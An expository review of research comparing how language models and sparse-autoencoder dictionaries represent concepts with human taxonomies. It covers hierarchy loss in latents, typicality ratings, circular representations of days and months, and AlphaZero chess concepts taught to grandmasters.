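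If the dictionary preserved the human hierarchy, each concept's node would lie inside the node of every broader concept it falls under. This was true for only 0.8% of the 58,104 pairs tested. The table shows two kinds of pair separately, compares each with random subsets of the same parent, and omits the few pairs whose order was reversed.

| Human pair | Still nested | Same node | Child's node lies elsewhere | Parent has no node |
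|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter beginning within a letter ("st" in "s") | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random words from the letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list within a group (weekdays in "time") | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random words from the group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

If a parent and child concept share a node, the dictionary represents only the general concept. If the child's node lies elsewhere, the dictionary represents both concepts but not the link between them, and it can also introduce new relations. In one dictionary, for example, words beginning with "tw" fell under the node for W instead of the node for T because they also have a W near the start.

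The word lists are closer to a real taxonomy than the letters are. The lists stayed nested far more often than random subsets did, so the dictionaries contain some of this hierarchy, but most of the links were lost. The percentages rest on only 11 pairs of lists and groups, each tested in all 36 SAEs. The tests also used isolated tokens, so they can't detect concepts that depend on a sentence.

The comparison can also start from the dictionary. For each latent, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest other latent that contained at least 70% of its tokens and treated it as the parent. A language model then wrote a short rule for each latent in the pair, and the researchers tested the rules on new tokens. A pair passed if the parent's rule covered the child's tokens and the child's rule excluded the rest of the parent's tokens.

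| Parent is active on | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| under 1% of tokens | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% |

Latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, shared a parent latent for news media. When the researchers replaced the parents with other latents of the same size, no pair passed. So when a latent has a specific parent, the relation usually makes sense to people. But 87% of the latents with a parent had a broad one, and almost none of those relations made sense.

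The two directions give such different results partly because starting from the dictionary is easier. A language model can then write whatever description fits a latent, whereas starting from the taxonomy requires the dictionary to contain a latent for a category that someone else chose. It is therefore easier for an overseer to work out what a latent means than to find every latent concerned with a given category.

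*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports an even lower share of taxonomic relations. It examined links between latents with nested activation contexts, and counted a link as taxonomic if the latents shared at least half of their eight strongest tokens. By this rule, 99.6% of 916 links in the core of the network and 95.2% of 3,409 others were not taxonomic. The rule is too strict to show how many links are taxonomic, because a good "animal" latent need not have any breed of dog among its top eight tokens. The paper's worked example is more convincing. Under a latent for words such as "Although" and "Despite" at the start of a sentence, it finds only three real specialisations among the broader latents, and the others are there because they occur in similar contexts.

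Nesting can appear even when the data contain no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on points from clusters in a plane that overlapped but did not contain one another. The regions that the latents assigned to inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the regions assigned to those outer clusters covered 70% to 73% of the inner ones. Someone looking only at the activations would mistake the inner clusters for parents of the outer ones.

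### Building the human taxonomy in

When learned dictionaries preserve little of a human taxonomy, researchers can impose one. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stacks three SAEs, one for each level of a small taxonomy, and reserves a latent for every category. One taxonomy has 18 kinds of animal at the bottom, six groups such as mammals above them and two broader groups at the top. During training, the latent for "mammal" has to be active whenever the one for "cow" or "bat" is. The other latents in each SAE are trained without labels.

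This dictionary was trained only on questions about specific categories. In tests on GPT-2 small, it still identified the category in questions about general ones much more reliably than unsupervised SAEs did, by up to 31 percentage points. Suppressing one category's latent removed the model's answers about that category but left nearly all its other answers intact.

Agreement on the trained animals shows little about the model, because training forces these latents to match the taxonomy. Animals left out of the dictionary's training are a better test. On such unseen concepts, the dictionary outperformed other SAEs by up to 38 points. For example, when it was trained on honeybees but not beetles, questions about beetles still activated the latent for insects. The language model's activations for the two insects must therefore have had something in common. But Guo and colleagues had first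 fine-tuned the language model, GPT-2, on questions about the taxonomy's links, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 would have grouped the insects together without that fine-tuning.

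## Do models group things as people do, and see the same members as typical?

Psychologists' typicality ratings show that people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. WordNet and ImageNet don't include this information, so the ratings allow a finer comparison. On the simplest measures, language models' activations fall into roughly the groups that people use but hardly reflect typicality. Other studies of similar models find a much closer match with human judgements, and a good part of the disagreement seems to come from how each study measures similarity.

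### Clusters, labels and rankings

Shani and colleagues took their human data from classic experiments by Rosch (1973 and 1975) and by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as fruit, furniture and birds. They compared these data with more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each item they took two kinds of vector. The *static embedding* is the fixed vector that a model looks up for a token before any processing. The contextual vector is the activation at a later layer when the model reads, for example, "This is a robin." When an item had several tokens, they averaged the vectors.

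To test category boundaries, they ran k-means, a standard algorithm that looks for the clusters with the least spread around their centres. They set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories and scored the result by adjusted mutual information (AMI).

Suppose people sort six animals into birds (robin, sparrow, penguin) and fish (trout, salmon, shark), while a model's clusters put the penguin with the fish. It takes one bit of information to say whether an animal is a bird or a fish. Knowing its cluster supplies 0.46 bits of this on average, but random clusters of the same sizes would supply 0.18 by luck. AMI subtracts the luck and divides by the most that was possible beyond it:

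$$\text{AMI} = \frac{0.46 - 0.18}{1 - 0.18} \approx 0.34.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In a set this small, one misplaced penguin is expensive.

The paper's main text gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older Google model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The 0.45 figure is doubtful because the paper's detailed table lists values between about 0 and 0.29 for static embeddings. Bolik and colleagues repeated the test on eight models and found 0.06 to 0.12 for static embeddings and 0.30 to 0.49 for the best layers. So the agreement at the best layer is real, but most of it probably develops as the model processes the word in a sentence.

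Agreement with human categories also develops early in training. Shani and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-7B, through 57 saved stages. Its agreement score (AMI) rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and improved only slowly after that.

For typicality, they calculated the cosine between each item's vector and that of its category's name, then compared the resulting order with people's. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are $n$ items,

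$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose people rank five birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, owl, ostrich, penguin, and a model ranks them owl, ostrich, robin, sparrow, penguin. Four birds are two places out, so $\sum d^2 = 16$ and $\rho = 1 - 96/120 = 0.2$. The model puts the penguin last, as people do, but it puts the ostrich ahead of the robin. Most of the models did no better than this correlation of 0.2. The table shows some of the correlations for static embeddings.

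| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP's text half (one version) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The layers with the best clusters usually did even worse. BERT-large, for example, fell to between −0.12 and 0.15. Shani and colleagues infer that the layers that best separate categories preserve little of the structure within each category.

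The paper is not entirely clear about what it measured. Its text describes comparing items with the category's name, but the captions of its detailed results mention the centre of the cluster. The captions also say that higher human scores mean *less* typical items. If taken literally, a positive correlation would mean that a model represents penguins as more typical birds than robins. The text treats positive values as agreement with people, so the researchers presumably reversed the ratings. Either way, the correlations for the large models are weak.

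Word2vec has better typicality scores than Llama 3.1 70B, but it is unlikely to contain more information about birds, since it only records which words occur near each other. It may score higher because it has a vector for each whole word. Llama's vocabulary splits the items into 2.2 tokens on average, and the average of two word fragments may not mean much before the model has combined them. Shani and colleagues reply that the number of tokens doesn't correlate with their results. That makes fragments a less likely explanation for the scores, but the cosine with a category's name may still be a poor measure of what a large model represents.

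### Do models compress better than people?

The paper's most striking claim is that models balance compression against meaning "more optimally" than people do. It rests on a score for any way of sorting items $X$ into clusters $C$, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre $\bar e_c$ of its cluster. The researchers set $\beta$ to 1. Clusters made by k-means from a model's vectors scored lower than the human categories in every comparison, and Shani and colleagues conclude that human concepts have a richer but less statistically efficient structure than those of models.

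The second term favours k-means clusters over human categories because it measures spread in the model's own space, which k-means minimises. For example, if four animals lie on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the dog at 5, k-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the dog, leaving each animal 0.5 from its centre. People pair the two birds and the two mammals, which leaves each animal 2 from its centre.

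| Grouping | First term | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means: robin + bat, penguin + dog | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Human: robin + penguin, bat + dog | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The human categories are more spread out than the k-means clusters because they don't match this model's distances. If the model's space had matched human categories perfectly, the two groupings would have been equally spread out. With the same number of clusters, human categories can't be less spread out than the best k-means solution in any model, so this result doesn't show whether people's concepts are compact by people's own sense of similarity.

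The first term also has a problem, because it depends only on cluster sizes. Rosch's 1973 data have 48 items in eight categories. For eight equal lists the term is 3 bits, the maximum for eight clusters, whereas for one cluster of 27 and seven of 3 it would be only 2.2. The psychologists chose how many items to list under each category, so a high value reflects the experiment's design, not the efficiency of human thought.

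A better test would measure the spread of both groupings in a space that neither was derived from, such as a different model's space or one built from people's similarity judgements. If the model's clusters still scored better than the human categories, the claim would have some support. Shani and colleagues did check whether the score predicts ability, and among 13 models they found no significant relation to results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions ($r = -0.20$). They take this as a sign that human "inefficiency" may serve flexible thinking, but it could equally be a sign that the score doesn't measure anything that matters for a model's performance.

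### Sets of active latents

SAE latents are supposed to be closer to human concepts than raw activations, so they might reveal typicality that cosine similarity misses. Bolik and colleagues tested this with the same human data. They represented each word by its *signature*, the set of latents active on it. To measure the similarity of two words, they divided the number of latents the words share by the number active on either. If "robin" activates ten latents and "bird" activates eight, with six in common, the similarity is 6/12 = 0.5.

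The table gives the highest AMI at any layer. For the Gemma models there were six dictionaries each, which differed in width and sparsity.

| Model | Activations | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Signatures do about as well as activations in Gemma and worse in the other models. In the larger Gemma models, signatures from the best of six dictionaries do slightly better than activations, but picking the best of six gives the signatures an advantage.

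For most categories, correlations with human typicality ratings were scattered around zero, whether they were computed from activations or signatures. The signatures agreed with the similarities between the same model's activations, but far from perfectly. A dictionary apparently preserves much of the model's similarity structure without making it more like people's.

This is a harsh test of latents, because a signature leaves out how strongly each one is active. A "bird" latent might respond at 5 to a robin and at 1 to a penguin, which would track typicality well, but the two words' signatures would be the same on that latent. Training favors absorption more for common child concepts, so absorption could even push the ranking the wrong way by keeping the general latent inactive on familiar birds. However, the model's activations have neither problem, and their correlations were no better.

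### What a yellow shovel loses

Bolik and colleagues then tested whether a concept's signature keeps all its latents when the concept is made more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents to the signature of "shovel" and remove none. In synthetic activations built from independent concepts, SAEs with enough latents came close to this ideal.

Real models, by contrast, lost some of a noun's latents when adjectives were added. The researchers wrote 200 series of phrases, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun itself. If "shovel" activates five latents alone and only three of them after "yellow", the loss rate is 2/5, or 40%. Typical loss rates were between 20% and 60%. They rose with depth, reaching around 50% in the deeper layers after one adjective and roughly 20 percentage points more after five. The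 first adjective usually caused the largest loss. This matters to anyone who monitors a model through such latents.

There are several possible explanations, and none seems to be enough alone:

- *The model has already used the information.* In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents would have been active at an earlier layer, usually on the same noun.
- *The latents have slipped below their threshold.* On the noun, about 80% of those earlier-active latents were close to zero and few were strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, however, nearly all were negative.
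- *Other latents interfere.* Adding random latent directions to an activation could silence as many latents in some layers, but the losses didn't increase with depth as the real ones did.
- *A more specific latent has absorbed a general one.* The Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma, which should suffer less from absorption, had losses much like those of other designs.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the other designs were used with other language models, so the comparison varies both the design and the model. The dictionary for GPT-2 small is also a Top-K SAE, so any newly active latent has to displace another.

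The loss rate may also overstate how much of the shovel's signature is lost. In "This is a yellow shovel", the noun follows an adjective instead of an article and comes one place later than in "This is a shovel". A latent that tracks the preceding word or the position should therefore switch off for reasons unrelated to shovels. The rate also gives a barely active latent the same weight as a dominant one. A useful control would insert a word that leaves the object's description unchanged, or count only latents that respond to shovels in many different sentences. Even so, the result shows that we can't treat a signature as a plain list of an object's properties, the way the first experiment did when measuring similarity.

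### Studies that find a closer match

Much of the evidence on how people group things comes from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. How alike two objects seem can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as foods when the third item is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. More than 12,000 people have made 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 everyday objects.

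Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected the same number of choices from two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long superseded. They looked for a small set of dimensions that would reproduce the choices and found 66, most of them easy to interpret. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern" as examples. The objects' positions on these dimensions also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that accept images agreed with people's choices better than models that only read text.

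Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two things was more like a third, using 128 objects and 35,000 questions per model. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than those that weren't, but this may be partly because they are better at answering questions of any kind, not because their concepts are more human. Model size made little difference.

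These results conflict with those of Shani and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. If the objects were spread evenly over 50 categories, three chosen at random would all come from the same category about once in 2,500 trials. Most trials therefore test whether a model can tell different categories apart, such as vegetables and vehicles. A model could agree well with people on this task and still be poor at identifying which vegetables are typical.

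Some studies have tested typicality more directly, through a model's output. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found modest effects in the right direction. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that the probabilities models gave to items correlated with Rosch's 1975 rankings in nearly all categories. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used Italian categories and measured how predictable sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" were to a model. The sentences were often most predictable when X was the example that came most readily to people's minds, though less reliably for categories in which people named many examples.

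Word frequency could confound this kind of test. A sentence that begins with a common word is more probable than one that begins with a rare word, and typical members may simply have more common names. Rosch's work is also widely discussed, so a model's training data probably includes several statements that a robin is a typical bird.

Limited evidence suggests that models, like people, favor basic-level names. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) showed two models 28,250 pictures from 565 everyday categories and asked them to describe each picture in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision used the category's name for 60% of the pictures and Molmo 7B-D for 52%. When the prompt told them to answer as an expert in the subject, the figures fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also tend to use more specific names.

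Sawyer and colleagues treat anything above 50% as a preference for the basic level, but guessing wouldn't produce 50%, and the remaining answers aren't necessarily at another level. For example, "plane" is a basic-level answer, but it wouldn't match a picture filed under "airplane". The expert prompt also made the models use part of a 30-token limit to name their profession. In Rosch's experiment, the students chose the basic level almost 99% of the time. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but these results don't show a preference that strong.

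### Reading the same model in different ways

Some of the best matches with people come from models' activations, so the split is not simply between what models answer and what their activations contain. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3 70B a few examples of definitions paired with their words, then gave it another definition, such as one of the moon. They used the activation from which the model would produce the word. A definition avoids the ambiguity of a lone word like "bat".

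Comparing each of these activations with a prototype for every human category identified the right category 90.6% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with an AMI of 0.55, because the prototypes come from human labels, whereas k-means clusters the items without labels. It may split them by something else that varies more, such as how formal the words are. A model can keep birds and fish perfectly distinct and still get a low AMI if that distinction isn't among the largest in its space.

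Cosine similarity may distort typicality in a similar way, because it depends on everything a vector encodes, including features unrelated to typicality. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for how typical a bird is and the second for how often the word is a person's name. "Bird" is (1, 0), "penguin" is (1, 0.5) and "robin" is (2, 2). The cosine with "bird" is 0.89 for the penguin and 0.71 for the robin, so the penguin looks more typical. The first number alone correctly ranks the robin as more typical.

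Measuring words along a chosen direction avoids this. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used ten pairs of opposites to build a direction for each of 32 scales, such as soft–hard, and measured where 360 words fell along them. The positions correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.3 on the weakest scale and more than 0.8 on the strongest. Their models included Llama 3.1 70B, whose static embeddings reached only 0.12 to 0.16 on typicality. Moving a word along a direction also changed the models' answers. Pushing "piano" toward "beautiful" would also make the model more likely to call it soft, and such side effects were larger between scales whose directions were more alike.

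Xu and colleagues report equally good results for ratings within a category, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82 across 52 such scales. None of these scales measures typicality, and a model might have a direction for speed but none for typicality. Researchers could test this by fitting a direction from typical to atypical members in some categories and checking whether it also orders the members of the others.

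Measurement doesn't explain every gap between models and people, however. When Xu and colleagues used the models' activations to predict people's odd-one-out choices, the predictions were right 52.4% of the time. Guessing gives 33%, and inconsistency in people's own answers limits any method to about 68%. The errors were worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, likewise find that agreement with people fails for what we know through the senses and movement. Rosch's typical members are those that share the most attributes with the rest of their category. Many of those attributes are visible, so a model trained only on text may lack part of what makes a robin a typical bird.

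Image models also differ from people in which things they treat as similar. Researchers can compute a model's odd-one-out choice from its activations, without prompting it. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* does this by taking the two pictures with the largest dot product as the similar pair. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a model trained on people's choices reached 61.7% on the task, close to the ceiling of 66.7%. Using that model to train other image models raised their scores by 21% to 74% relative to their original scores. Models can therefore learn human-like similarity from pictures, but ordinary training doesn't fully produce it.

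How closely a model matches people depends on the measure, and the clearest evidence comes from asking one model about the same concepts in several ways. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared feature lists, choices among three items, and direct ratings of pairs. The table shows how much of the variation in human similarities each of the model's tasks accounted for.

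| Model's task | Human feature lists | Human choices among three | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices among three | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

This model looks very human-like judged by its feature lists alone, but not by its pair ratings alone. People gave much the same structure whichever way the researchers asked. The model's inconsistency is itself a mismatch with human concepts, and researchers could detect it only by comparing tasks. Newer models may well be more consistent.

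How closely models match people also depends on how the answers are scored. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of sentences correlated fairly well with people's, but agreement was much weaker on the overall pattern of which sentences resemble which.

Sometimes a model's activations reflect a category that its answers don't. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how six models represent numerals near the points where the number of digits changes, such as between 99 and 100. In every layer the study focused on, the activations for numerals on opposite sides of such a boundary were further apart than the sizes of the numbers alone would predict. Only two of the models could name the distinction when asked.

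## Which concepts in a model fit no human category tree?

Comparisons with WordNet start from categories that people already have, so they can't reveal concepts that don't fit in a taxonomy. Researchers have found several such concepts by other methods. Some are familiar to everyone, but the model arranges them in a circle or along a curve. Others group things by spelling or context, and a few, in a chess-playing system, were new even to grandmasters. Whether we should expect more of these concepts in future models depends on why minds form the categories they do, a long-disputed question on which there is some new evidence.

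### A week is a circle

A taxonomy can list the seven days as children of "day of the week", but siblings in a tree have no order, so it can't record that Tuesday is next to Wednesday or that Sunday leads back to Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B do have this order, with the days and the months arranged around circles. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century also lie in order around a circle.

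Specifying a point on a circle takes two numbers, but two numbers can also represent two separate concepts. Engels and colleagues therefore call a concept reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never present together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent. Dog breeds are never present together, since a dog has only one breed, and the same is usually true of siblings in a taxonomy. A dictionary can therefore give each breed its own latent without losing information. The circle of days doesn't split in either way. In real activations, reducibility is a matter of degree, but the days, months and years, which the researchers had first picked out by eye, scored among the most irreducible groups in GPT-2.

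A circle might simply result from which words appear together in text, as the tree in word vectors seems to. Engels and colleagues therefore also edited the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to test whether the models use the circles. They report that both models use them to count forward through the days of the week and the months of the year.

### How a dictionary breaks up a circle

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent such a curve. (A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface.) In global capture, the same small group of latents is active at every point on the curve. In local capture, different latents cover different stretches.

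Suppose each day's activation has a part that all seven days share and a part that gives its position on a circle. Monday is at 0 degrees, and each later day is about 51 degrees further round. Three latents can cover the whole week if their directions reach the corners of a triangle drawn around the circle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each day is then a mixture of the three:

| Day | Latent A (0°) | Latent B (120°) | Latent C (240°) | Local alternative |
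|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 67% | 17% | 17% | "Monday" only |
| Tuesday | 54% | 46% | under 1% | "Tuesday" only |
| Wednesday | 26% | 65% | 9% | "Wednesday" only |
| Thursday | 3% | 61% | 36% | "Thursday" only |

The global dictionary uses only three latents and preserves the order of the days, but none of the three is a category. Latent A, for example, is strongest on Monday, then on Sunday and Tuesday, so it would be hard to name. The seven local latents are easy to name, but you can't tell from their names that the days form a circle.

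Sparsity favours the local version for the same reason it favoured a merged latent for elephants. If the circle's radius equals the length of the shared part and every direction has length 1, the strengths of the three global latents add up to 2.24 on any day, while a single local latent has a strength of only 1.41.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, including the Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. With every design, rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the curve has dimensions, and the latents covered overlapping stretches of it. The researchers call this dilution. Much of the work took place at Goodfire, whose companion article, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate,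 but a person reading them would see two weather topics and could easily miss that the model has a temperature scale.

How well latents capture a shape depends on how many may be active at once. In synthetic activations that mixed 48 known shapes, they did best when about four could be active. Latents can also divide a curve in several equally good ways, which may be one reason dictionaries from separate training runs differ.

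Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions to put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues found that this worked poorly in Llama, and that it was better to group latents by whether they tend to be active together or exclude one another. They compared the methods on only three curves, with three latents each, so the result is weak evidence for choosing between them.

The researchers also moved activations gradually from the centre of one day to the next, and the model's output changed smoothly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a gradual push in almost any direction changes a network's output gradually. A better test would be to move activations from Tuesday to Friday and check whether Wednesday and Thursday become the most likely answers on the way.

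### Groupings by spelling and context

Most of the dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained had latents for the last digit of a year. Such a latent might be active on 1907, 1917 and 1927, which a human tree of dates would put in different decades. These years have little in common except how we write them. The latents for letters near the start of a word also follow the form of words, as does CLIP's grouping of billiards with swimming pools, which share the word "pool".

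Other groupings follow context. When Bhalla and colleagues searched Llama's dictionary for latents that depend on one another, they found a curve representing how uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. A taxonomy of things has no branch for this, since measurements of mass, distance and temperature can all be uncertain. But people do have words for measurement error, and they also group things across taxonomic categories, as a removal firm does when it packs fragile items together.

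Evidence for such groupings also exists in older models. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about words in context, but made it first choose among several unlabelled subclasses. The subclasses it found in the activations of ELMo and BERT included some standard ones, such as names of people, but also separated large numbers from small ones, which the standard labels don't. Forcing the classifier to choose will always produce some subclasses, so the result is only meaningful if they are stable, as the paper reports they were.

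*Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) found that GPT-4 grouped everyday objects differently from people by default. This is weaker evidence that the model has unfamiliar concepts, because it comes from one kind of request, and the odd-one-out studies show that a model can look much more human when researchers ask in another way.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that strong players lack. They then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

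AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers took positions where two late versions of the system chose different moves, and compared the continuation that AlphaZero selected with ones it rejected. They looked for a sparse direction along which the selected continuation scored higher at every step. Such a direction might represent something that the selected moves help bring about. If the moves served to prevent something, the researchers looked for a lower score instead.

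Most candidates failed one of two tests. The first used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions for a concept. This earlier version trained on some of those positions and was then scored on others. The test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test kept a candidate direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would pass both tests.

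The second test measures novelty rather indirectly. AlphaZero's network produced both sets of activations, so the test shows what is distinctive about the positions in AlphaZero's games. It can't measure what human players knew, so it misses any plan they considered but didn't play.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

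| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle after the lesson than before.

All the grandmasters improved, but the study had no comparison group that saw AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. The grandmasters may have learned specific concepts, or just become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. The new puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers did include a comparison for the artificial students, and studying positions chosen for the concept helped them more than studying random ones.

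In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the same square. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, the weakness later justified giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The teaching seems to have failed for another concept, playing for space despite having fewer pieces or pawns. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

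Schut and colleagues describe the first concept as a combination of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. Chess players have words for all three but usually treat them as separate themes. The concept can therefore be described, though it would take a paragraph, and it cuts across the categories people use to learn the game.

### New words for a model's concepts

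Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for a model's concepts that fit no human category. They accept that a long description may always be possible, but a word would be easier to combine with the rest of our language. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats or courthouses.

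Hewitt and colleagues also argue that using a new word helps prevent wishful thinking. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single number in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word "sentiment" to show that it means the machine's version, which may differ from ours in ways nobody has checked. The label "birds" would call for the same caution, since that latent had angels beneath it.

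As a demonstration, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied. Both convey human concepts to the model. Only a third word, for what the model counts as a good response, conveys a concept from the model to people, and "good response" is already a familiar idea. The paper also assumes that people and machines have different concepts, so it provides no independent evidence that they do.

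Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't explain it. The grandmasters learned concepts without names by studying examples, but they were experts who were already close to understanding them. It is less clear who could learn an unfamiliar concept from a model trained on all kinds of text, or how anyone would choose which of its 65,000 latents to name.

### Would different minds settle on the same categories?

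According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, unfamiliar concepts should be the exception. It combines three claims:

- A short summary of most physical systems contains everything that matters at a distance. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.
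- These summaries are the concepts people use every day.
- Many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. (Its "latents" are hidden variables in a model of the world, not entries in an SAE's dictionary.) Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two distant regions of a gas, and each uses some variable to explain how the regions are connected. Alice can be certain that her variable follows from Bob's, whatever his is, only if hers meets two conditions. She must be able to work it out from either region alone, and once she knows it, observing one region must not help her predict the other. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions.

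The second condition is necessary because Bob might use the complete state of either region as his variable, so Alice's variable must follow from each region alone. The two conditions are also sufficient, because anything Alice can work out from each region alone is information the regions share, and Bob's variable must contain all of that information to explain their connection.

The guarantee is narrower than the hypothesis, because Bob might track every molecule and so be able to work out the temperature without ever having formed the concept. Variables that meet both conditions don't always exist, and in practice they usually meet them only approximately. The theorem is also hard to apply to taxonomies, because any two variables that meet the conditions for the same observations must determine each other. Knowing that an animal is a corgi tells us it is a dog, but not the reverse, so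 "corgi" and "dog" can't both qualify. Deriving a taxonomy would require different observations for each level.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds that share categories do so mostly because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the category "blue". Goals also affect which categories a system forms. For example, two identical programs might play on a six-by-six grid of black or white squares, with one earning points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the middle black and the rim white. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably come to distinguish top from bottom, and the second middle from rim.

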